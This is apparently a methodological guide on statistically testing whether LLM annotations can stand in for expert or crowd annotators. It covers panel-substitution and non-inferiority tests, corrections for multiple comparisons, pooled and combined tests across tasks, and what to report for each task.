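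Careless human annotators are also easy to match. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how well the humans agreed. If agreement was low, they recommend using an allowance below 0.1 and more items. They suggest that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, but with an allowance of 0.1 the LLMs typically needed 100 to 150.

Many libraries have only one specialist in a subject. For this case, the paper describes a variant that uses the specialist's labels as the reference and compares how well the LLM and non-experts, such as students, match them. This can show that the LLM is a better stand-in for the specialist than a student would be, but not that it is as good as the specialist, whose labels are correct by definition. Choosing weak students would also make any LLM look good.

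### Replacing one member of a panel

Another approach swaps the LLM into a group of human annotators and checks whether the group's agreement changes. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, describe this as a statistical version of the Turing test. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha has the same scale as kappa but works with any number of annotators and with missing labels.

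The researchers started with two groups of people who had labelled the same items. They replaced each member of the first group in turn with GPT-4o mini, recalculated alpha on random resamples of the items, and averaged the results. They then used two one-sided tests to check whether this average was equivalent to the alpha of the all-human group. They based the equivalence margin on the difference in alpha between the two human groups. Each p-value below is the larger of the two tests' p-values, and a small value supports equivalence.

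| | MovieLens (film ratings) | PolitiFact (truth of political statements) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, LLM replaces one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, random labels replace one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value, LLM | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

He and colleagues conclude that the LLM was indistinguishable from a person on MovieLens but not on PolitiFact. But the PolitiFact result does not show that the LLM differed from people, just as a non-significant McNemar's test does not show a match. Alpha was almost the same with and without the LLM.

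Random labels came closer to passing on PolitiFact than the LLM did: their p-value was 0.092, compared with 0.155 for the LLM. He and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one person is inversely proportional to the size of the group. In a group of 43 people who barely agree, even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the margin of 0.034. The margin was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten repetitions, because it came from the difference in agreement between just two groups. If those groups had agreed equally well, the margin would have been zero and nothing could have passed.

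The test's formula also wrongly treats the resampled alphas as independent observations, so taking more resamples shrinks the standard error without any new labels. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the researchers increased the number of resamples from 50 to 500. The p-value of 0.004 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the LLM clearly fitted in better than random labels did.

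Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, keep the idea of a mixed panel but test for non-inferiority. They repeatedly resample the items, draw three human labels for each, and replace one of the three with the LLM's label. In each resample they calculate alpha for the human panel and the mixed panel, along with a margin:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The LLM passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the resamples. If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. The standard is therefore stricter when experts agree closely, whereas the alternative annotator test allows a larger margin when the annotators are experts. The method does not require a record of who gave each label, so it also works when different people judged different documents.

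The researchers checked the method on simulated annotators with controlled error rates. With 200 items, an LLM with fewer errors than the simulated humans passed 98% of the time, and one with more errors passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the pass rate for better LLMs fell to 88%. The alternative annotator test and a non-inferiority version of He and colleagues' test passed fewer of the better LLMs at the same rate of mistaken passes.

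When Omar and colleagues required equivalence with the same margin, the pass rate for better LLMs fell from 98.4% to 3.0%. An LLM that makes fewer errors than the people on a panel agrees with each of them more often than they agree with one another, so it raises alpha. If alpha rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the panel has become more consistent, but the LLM fails because the change exceeds a margin of 0.04. The test by He and colleagues has the same property. Equivalence makes sense for studying human variation, since an unusually consistent LLM would misrepresent the people it replaced, but it makes little sense for building a better index.

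Across 18 models and 20 real datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one of four prompting methods, although trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. No model passed on a set of expert judgments of image captions, where the human alpha was 0.87. With the default prompting method, the best model lowered alpha to 0.85, a drop of about 0.02, which exceeded the margin of 0.013.

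One image dataset also had independent correct answers, so the researchers could check the test against actual accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This strongly supports the method on that task, but naming the object in a picture is much less ambiguous than judging whether a document is relevant.

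The margin becomes too wide when human annotators hardly agree. In simulations, random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Neither MovieLens nor PolitiFact quite reaches that level.

A model can also pass against the whole panel but fail against a particular group. On a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all 123 annotators, but three of them failed when the panels contained only Latinx annotators. A library could run the same check separately for lawyers and historians who use one collection.

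### LLM agreement compared with human agreement

Other studies compare LLM–human agreement with human–human agreement without a formal test of matching. In the largest recent example, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. Thirteen LLMs, 165 crowd workers and the three authors, who are PhD students in political science and public policy, classified the texts using the same written instructions.

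Except for one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the students much less. The LLMs disagreed most on the texts that divided the students, both with people and with one another. Clearer instructions increased agreement among the students and between students and capable LLMs. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that researchers should not automatically side with the human when an LLM disagrees.

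Parts of the design may have made the students easier for the LLMs to match. The students did not discuss difficult cases or practise together, because the LLMs could not have taken part. Professional indexers do both, so they would probably agree with one another more. The researchers also wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, so the wording may have suited LLMs. They repeated the analysis with the more detailed original instructions from three studies, and the main findings held.

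In an image-retrieval study, people agreed with each other slightly more than they agreed with OpenAI's o3 model. For *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) had three people judge whether retrieved captions correctly described a picture. One was an expert and an author of the paper, and two were volunteers. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.68 for pairs of people, and between 0.57 and 0.61 for each person paired with o3.

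Whether this counts as a match depends on the margin. Replacing one of three people changes two of the three pairs on the panel. Using the middle of each range, we estimate that average agreement would fall from 0.66 to about (0.66 + 2 × 0.59)/3, or 0.61. Omar and colleagues' formula would allow a drop of only 0.034, and this one is about 0.05. The calculation is rough because it treats kappa and alpha as interchangeable, but it suggests that o3 would probably fail.

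The choice of judge also affected the search systems' scores. When pictures were the queries, one system's top result was correct for 79% according to the human labels and 67% according to o3's. When captions were the queries, the same system scored 70% with the human labels and 79% with o3's. There were only about 100 queries in each direction, but differences of 12 and 9 points are large enough to matter to someone choosing a system. The same system, Qwen3-VL-Embed, came first with both sets of labels in both directions.

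In *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026), students and Gemini 3.6 Flash each matched phrases in car advertisements to a list of the vehicle's possible features. The result favoured the LLM, with a kappa of 0.682 between students and the LLM, compared with 0.641 between students.

These two figures come from different samples, the first from 108 tasks that two students had both done and the second from 1,301 records. Difficulty varied greatly between records. The LLM chose exactly the same features as the student on 82% of records for which the student had chosen none, but on only 14% of those for which the student had chosen four or more. If the 108 tasks included a larger share of complicated records, that alone would make the students look less consistent than the LLM. The researchers had also refined the LLM's prompt on the same 1,301 records, which probably raised its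 score.

Even without these problems, the 108 tasks would leave considerable uncertainty. The published 95% intervals run from 0.549 to 0.725 for students and from 0.653 to 0.708 for the LLM. If the samples are treated as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to +0.13. Ventirozos and colleagues acknowledge the different samples and claim only that the LLM is as reliable as an additional human annotator. Calculating the LLM's agreement on the 108 tasks alone would have tested that claim more fairly.

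### Errors that people and LLMs share

These methods all measure agreement with people, so they cannot distinguish a correct answer from a common mistake. Suppose two of three auditors misread a legal term and wrongly mark ten documents as relevant, while the third gets them right. An LLM that misreads the term in the same way agrees with the majority on all ten. In the alternative annotator test, it would beat the third auditor on those documents because it shared the majority's mistake. An LLM could plausibly make the same mistake as people, since it learns from text that people wrote.

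Omar and colleagues accept that no test based only on human labels can detect errors that humans and the LLM share, but argue that their method still works reasonably well when such errors occur. They simulated items with one tempting wrong answer, which humans and the LLM both chose in at least half of their mistakes. LLMs that made more errors than the humans passed only 2% of the time, while those that made fewer always passed. When only the humans were prone to the tempting answer, the pass rate for LLMs that made fewer errors than the humans fell to 91%, because avoiding the common mistake made them agree with people less.

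This simulation shows that a worse annotator can fail the test even when errors are shared. The labels may still be wrong, and an LLM that passes could repeat the auditors' mistake on every new document. On a typical item, the simulated humans also gave the right answer more often than the tempting wrong one, so the results provide little evidence about questions that most experts get wrong.

Nakamura and colleagues answer the objection differently. They argue that some texts have no single correct label, and that the human labels used as "truth" in other studies may contain the same errors. If LLMs agree with people as well as people agree with one another, and have difficulty with the same texts, Nakamura and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence that both measure the same thing. This is a good argument against treating one person's label as the truth, but annotators who share a misunderstanding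 would also agree, and might hesitate over the same texts.

Retrieval researchers can often look for evidence outside the panel. Bing's researchers had feedback from the people who typed the queries, and a search experiment has a target document. A library could randomly sample documents on which its experts and the LLM all agree, and compare those labels with what searchers found useful.

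## Reporting p-values across several tasks

A library will often want to test LLM annotations on more than one subject. It might compare them with expert annotations in law, medicine, history, chemistry and physics, run McNemar's test on each, and report five p-values. It could then make any of three claims:

- The LLM differs from the expert on at least one task.
- The LLM differs from the expert on particular tasks, which the library names.
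- The LLM matches the expert on every task.

Each claim needs its own procedure.

### Naming the tasks that differ

If there is no true difference on any task, each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that with 100 tests it is 99.4%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, and several corrections keep it at or below 5%.

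The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of five p-values by 5, the next by 4, and so on, and raises any adjusted value lower than the previous one to match it. It controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and always yields at least as many significant differences, so there is little reason besides simplicity to prefer Bonferroni.

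The Benjamini–Hochberg method, like the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure described earlier, controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies the k-th smallest of five p-values by 5/k, then, starting from the largest p-value and working down, lowers any adjusted value that is higher than the one after it to match it.

| Task | Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
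| Law | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Medicine | 0.012 | 0.06 | 0.048 | 0.03 |
| History | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.031 |
| Chemistry | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.031 |
| Physics | 0.400 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At the 5% level, only the difference in law remains significant under Bonferroni. Holm also keeps medicine, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all four differences that were significant before correction. Under Holm, chemistry's adjusted p-value would be 0.025 × 2, or 0.05, but the method raises it to 0.06 to match history's. This step can give several comparisons the same adjusted p-value. In a comparison of nine LLMs in *evalci*, three pairs of models all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

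Correcting for multiple tests can change a study's conclusions. Dror and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of two programs that classify product reviews as positive or negative, on twelve combinations of training and test data. McNemar's test was significant for ten of the twelve before correction and for six after Holm's correction.

Researchers also have to decide which tests belong to the family. The *evalci* comparison highlights eight pairs of neighbouring models but corrects for all 36 possible pairs, because the software tested them all. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a claim about a single hypothesis needs no correction, however many others the researcher tests alongside it. On this view, a history librarian who only wants to know about history can use the raw p-value of 0.02. The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover a library that looks through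 five results and announces the most striking one, because that library is claiming that the LLM differs on at least one of the five, and any of the five tests could have produced a false positive.

### When researchers hope for "not significant"

Corrections for multiple comparisons protect readers from false claims of a difference, but they also make it easier for researchers to support a claim that LLM and expert annotations match.

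Suppose the history task has 100 items. The expert alone is right on 11 of them and the LLM alone on 2, so the LLM is nine percentage points less accurate. The exact p-value is 0.02, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to −2 points. If the library tested five subjects and history had the smallest p-value, both Bonferroni and Holm would raise it to 0.11. The library could then report "no significant differences after correction for multiple testing", which sounds cautious but leaves out the best evidence against the library's claim. With 20 subjects, the adjusted p-value would be 0.45, so testing more subjects would make the LLM's lower accuracy in history look even less important.

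A library that hopes to replace its experts should publish the uncorrected p-values and intervals alongside the corrected ones. If one of five tests, say history, has an uncorrected p-value of 0.02, the result may well be a false positive, but the library should test more history items to find out.

### Small losses on every task

Testing each task separately can miss a consistent loss in accuracy, even without correction. Suppose each of the five tasks has 100 items, with b = 10 and c = 4. The exact p-value is 0.18 on every task, and Holm raises all five to 0.90. Yet the LLM is six points behind on all five tasks, which would be unlikely if it were as accurate as the expert.

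Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several tasks into one p-value. All three are one-sided, and here they test whether the LLM is worse than the expert on at least one task.

The pooled test sums the counts across tasks and treats them as one dataset. The totals are 50 and 20, which give a p-value of 0.0002 one-sided or 0.0004 two-sided. Over all 500 items, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.2 to −2.8 points.

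The max-drop test uses the largest value of (b − c)/√(b + c) across the five tasks, here 1.60, which comes from the task with the strongest evidence of a loss. It simulates fair coin tosses, using the same number of discordant pairs on each task, and records how often the largest of the five simulated values is at least 1.60. This happens about 38% of the time, so the p-value is 0.38.

Fisher's method combines the one-sided p-values from the five tasks, each 0.09. The statistic is −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms, or 24.1. Under the null hypothesis it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, two per task, which gives a p-value of 0.007. Using the two-sided values of 0.18 would give 0.07, because they do not reflect that all five differences favour the expert.

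The three tests give different results because they are sensitive to different patterns. Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 tasks with 500 to 10,000 items each. The pooled test had the most power when every task had the same small loss, and the max-drop test had the most when only one task had a loss. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases.

A pooled test can miss a loss on one benchmark, as it did in a comparison of Llama-3.1 8B with a version whose weights were stored at lower precision. The comparison used six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. The original alone was right on 577 questions and the compressed version alone on 549, giving a pooled p-value of 0.21. But on one benchmark of 1,192 difficult science questions, the counts were 17 and 4. The max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. The larger benchmarks hid the loss in the pooled test,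 partly because the compressed version did slightly better on the largest one.

Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. That rule could in theory raise the false alarm rate to 15%, though the rate was usually lower in their simulations. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing one test in advance or by using a threshold of a third of 0.05 for each test. The two small p-values in this example would still fall below that stricter threshold.

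How researchers divide the data into tasks can also change the result. Splitting law into civil and criminal law leaves the pooled p-value unchanged but can change the other two.

Dror and colleagues use a related method to estimate how many tasks differ. To test whether the LLM is worse on at least four of five tasks, the researcher sets aside the three smallest one-sided p-values and applies Fisher's method to the remaining two. In the five-task example, this gives a p-value of 0.047. The tests for at least one, two and three tasks are also significant, but the test for all five gives a p-value of 0.09. The library can therefore be 95% confident that the LLM is worse on at least four of the five subjects, although it cannot identify any of them individually. The calculation assumes the tasks are independent.

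### Large differences that cancel out

Pooling can also hide large differences in opposite directions. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a program that measures similarity of writing style. Each had to tell which of two continuations of a text was written by a person. When a Llama model had written the other continuation, the style program was right on 80.5% of 600 items and GPT-4o on 84.7%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.08), but the results varied widely between types of text.

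| Text type (100 items each) | Style program | GPT-4o | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 100% | 50% | below 0.000001 |
| Fiction | 67% | 100% | below 0.000001 |
| Academic | 55% | 87% | below 0.000001 |
| Blogs | 85% | 95% | 0.04 |
| Film and TV scripts | 88% | 91% | 0.65 |
| News | 88% | 85% | 0.68 |

The style program was right on every spoken item and GPT-4o on every fiction item, so the discordant counts follow from the accuracies. Only the style program was right on 50 spoken items, and only GPT-4o was right on 33 fiction items. Replacing the style program with GPT-4o would raise the number of correct answers on fiction and academic texts by about half, but would halve it on spoken text such as podcasts. GPT-4o's overall lead of four points also depends on Abbas's choice of 100 items per type. With twice as many spoken items and the same accuracies, the style program would have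 come out ahead.

The three largest differences easily survive Holm's correction across the six text types, but the difference for blogs does not (adjusted p = 0.12). The overall p-value does not show this variation, and a library that reports only an average over its subjects could likewise miss differences between them.

### Several models on the same items

The problem of multiple tests also arises when researchers compare several annotators on one task. Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to this case. Its null hypothesis is that all the annotators are equally accurate. For k annotators,

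Q = (k − 1) × (k × ΣG² − T²) / (k × T − ΣL²)

where G is the number of items that each annotator gets right, L is the number of annotators who are right on each item, and T is the total number of correct answers. Under the null hypothesis, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two annotators, the formula reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c).

Bakhsh and Ageely (2026), in *Enhancing medical education with AI*, gave seven LLMs 120 multiple-choice radiology questions written for medical students. Cochran's Q test found a significant difference in accuracy among the models (Q = 13.58, p = 0.035), so they ran McNemar's test on all 21 pairs. Claude 4 answered 86.7% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot each answered 75.0% correctly. The p-values for Claude 4 were 0.011 against Gemini and 0.018 against Copilot. The Bonferroni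 correction raised them to 0.23 and 0.37, and no pair of models remained significantly different.

Bakhsh and Ageely rightly conclude that they have not confirmed Claude's lead, but this does not show that the models perform equally well. The published test statistic implies that only Claude was right on 20 questions and only Gemini on 6, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points for Claude's lead. With the same 26 discordant pairs, the lead would have remained significant after correction only if the split had been at least 22 to 4, a lead of 15 points.

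Dividing the questions into groups also made differences harder to detect. Cochran's Q test was significant for all 120 questions together, but its p-values were 0.45 for the 60 with images and 0.68 for the 60 without. Some topics had only three or four questions, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

When a library compares one expert with six LLMs, Q might be significant because the LLMs differ from one another, even if none differs from the expert. If the library only wants to know how each LLM compares with the expert, it can run six tests instead of 21, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0024 to 0.0083.

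Tests that share an annotator or a set of items tend to give correlated results, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. In simulations of small studies, Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) found that the Romano–Wolf method worked best with 30 items or more. It accounts for the correlation between tests by resampling whole items, keeping all the annotators' scores for an item together. For smaller samples, or when one outcome is very rare, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method, which improves on Holm by using the logical relationships between hypotheses. For example, if annotators A and B differ in accuracy, annotator C cannot be equal to both.

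Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, ran 25 McNemar tests on five LLMs with different prompts. All the results they reported as significant stayed significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 23 of the 25 did after Bonferroni correction. They tested only pairs whose accuracies were at least a full confidence interval apart, a rule they describe as conservative because it leaves out marginal differences. But this means they chose the tests by looking at the results, so correcting for 25 tests doesn't cover all the comparisons they considered. Many of the p-values were below 0.00001 and would stay significant under a much stricter correction, but some of the weaker results might not.

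The rule is more of a problem for claims of a match. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula call a small model equivalent to a larger one when its accuracy is within one confidence interval of the larger model's. The interval was ±1.2 points on a dataset of 7,663 questions and ±4.1 points on one of 655, so a three-point gap would count as a difference on the large dataset and a match on the small one. The margin should depend on how much accuracy users can tolerate losing, not on the number of questions.

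### Matching on every task

The library needs an intersection-union test to show that the LLM matches the expert on all five subjects. The null hypothesis is that the LLM is worse than the expert by the margin or more on at least one subject. The library runs a non-inferiority test on each subject and claims a match on all five only if every test is significant. It can use equivalence tests instead if the LLM doing better than the expert would also be a problem.

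Each test uses the full significance level, with no correction. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* describes the same "all-or-none" rule for drug trials that must show a benefit on several outcomes. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* notes that the approach extends to non-inferiority tests.

The five tests need no correction because the LLM has to pass all of them. Suppose the LLM is truly worse than the margin allows in medicine. The library can make a false claim only if the LLM passes the medicine test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time at the usual one-sided level. Requiring the LLM to pass the other four tests as well cannot make a false claim more likely. By contrast, when researchers look for a difference in any one of several tests, each extra test gives them another chance to find one by luck.

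The drawback of requiring every test to pass is low power. If the LLM truly matches the expert and each test has 80% power, the chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, when the tests are independent. With two tests, the chance is 64% (*Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*). If the results are positively related, the chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 80%.

To have an 80% chance of passing all five independent tests, the library needs about 95.6% power on each. With 18% discordance, a five-point margin and no true difference, that takes about 970 queries per subject instead of 565, or 4,850 in total. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives a comparable example for a drug trial, which needs 64 patients per group with one outcome. With two outcomes, it needs 78 to show a benefit on at least one and 83 to show a benefit on both.

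In the five-task example, the LLM is six points behind on every task, so it fails all five tests, which use a five-point margin. The study was also far too small to show a match. An LLM exactly as accurate as the expert, with the same 14% discordance, would pass each test only about 27% of the time and all five in about one study out of 750.

A library that can't run such a large study could make the weaker claim that the average loss over all five subjects is within the margin. This takes far fewer items but allows a large loss in one subject. A separate limit for each subject would reduce that risk. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of how AI agents use stored memories, set a combined rule of this kind in advance. It required a pooled improvement of at least ten points with a p-value below 0.05, and no drop of more than three points in task accuracy. With 100 items per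 subject, however, an observed loss of less than three points would be weak evidence that the true loss is small, since it could easily be ten points.

The library might also want to say that the LLM matches the experts in law and physics but not in the other subjects. It could then wrongly claim a match in any of the five subjects, so it should apply Holm's correction to the non-inferiority p-values. Here the correction rightly makes a match harder to claim.

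### Tasks that share items

Suppose the five tasks are different kinds of annotation for the same 100 documents, such as subject terms, summaries and relevance labels. A document that confuses the LLM on one task may also confuse it on the others. In the extreme case, the expert does better on the same ten documents in every task, and the LLM does better on the same four. The pooled counts are still 50 and 20, but the library has only 14 independent discordant documents, so the correct p-value is 0.18 instead of 0.0004. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the p-value would be about 0.02.

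The library can still pool the tasks if it treats the document as the unit. For each document, it counts the tasks that only the LLM got right, subtracts the number that only the expert got right, and runs a permutation test on these differences. The permutation then swaps the LLM and expert results for all five of a document's tasks together.

Fisher's method and the max-drop simulation also assume independent tasks. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 tests with no real differences, about two thirds of them correlated. The count of differences was wrongly above zero in 23% of runs using Fisher's method, compared with 5% using Bonferroni.

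Bonferroni, Holm and the intersection-union test are valid however the tasks are related. Benjamini–Hochberg can fail to control the false discovery rate under some kinds of dependence, which the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure avoids. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which is about training teams of LLM agents, uses Holm across four benchmarks because it scores the same trained models on all of them. If a library uses one prompt for every subject, its results may also be dependent even if no documents overlap, since a badly worded instruction could affect all five.

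### Tasks chosen after the results

An LLM can appear to match experts on every task in a list only because of how the tasks were selected. Suppose a library tests 20 subjects with 200 queries each, and the LLM is truly four points worse on every one. At the 27% power calculated earlier for this test, about 15 subjects will show no significant difference. If the library publishes only those, readers will see 15 apparent matches. The confidence intervals will also be too favourable to the LLM, because the observed loss in the selected subjects will average only about 2.7 points.

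*Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) warns that the usual lower limit on how many tasks differ can also be too high when researchers choose the set of tasks after seeing the results.

The simplest protection is to list the tasks, margins and combined tests before scoring anything, and then report every task. A library that decides afterwards to use the LLM only for subjects where it did well should test it again on new items from those subjects.

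### What to show for each task

A higher p-value does not necessarily mean that LLM and expert annotations match more closely, as these four invented tasks show. The library has set a stricter margin for relevance labels because it uses them to choose between search systems with similar scores.

| Task | n | b | c | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Margin | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
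| Relevance labels | 600 | 40 | 38 | −0.3 | −3.2 to +2.6 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Medical index terms | 300 | 6 | 9 | +1.0 | −1.7 to +3.7 | 5 | 0.61 |
| History summaries | 50 | 5 | 2 | −6.0 | −17.0 to +5.4 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Legal index terms | 2,000 | 120 | 90 | −1.5 | −2.9 to −0.1 | 5 | 0.045 |

The legal index terms have the lowest p-value and the only significant difference, yet the LLM is clearly within the non-inferiority margin there. The history summaries have a p-value ten times as high, but the LLM could be 17 points worse. The relevance labels have a p-value of 0.91 and still narrowly miss their stricter margin. Only the two sets of index terms pass the non-inferiority test, so the library cannot claim that the LLM matches the experts on every task.

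The intervals use the Bonett–Price method, which adds 1 to both b and c and 2 to n before applying the usual formula. Arawjo recommends it for small paired samples. In simulations with 15 to 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true difference at least 90% of the time in every setting, while ordinary bootstrap intervals almost never contained it in some settings.

Each row of the table should include n, b, c, the difference, its interval and the margin. If some items come from the same document, the row should also include the number of documents. Readers can then check the results and pool the tasks themselves. If the table includes corrected p-values, it should also include the raw ones and the number of tests the correction covers.
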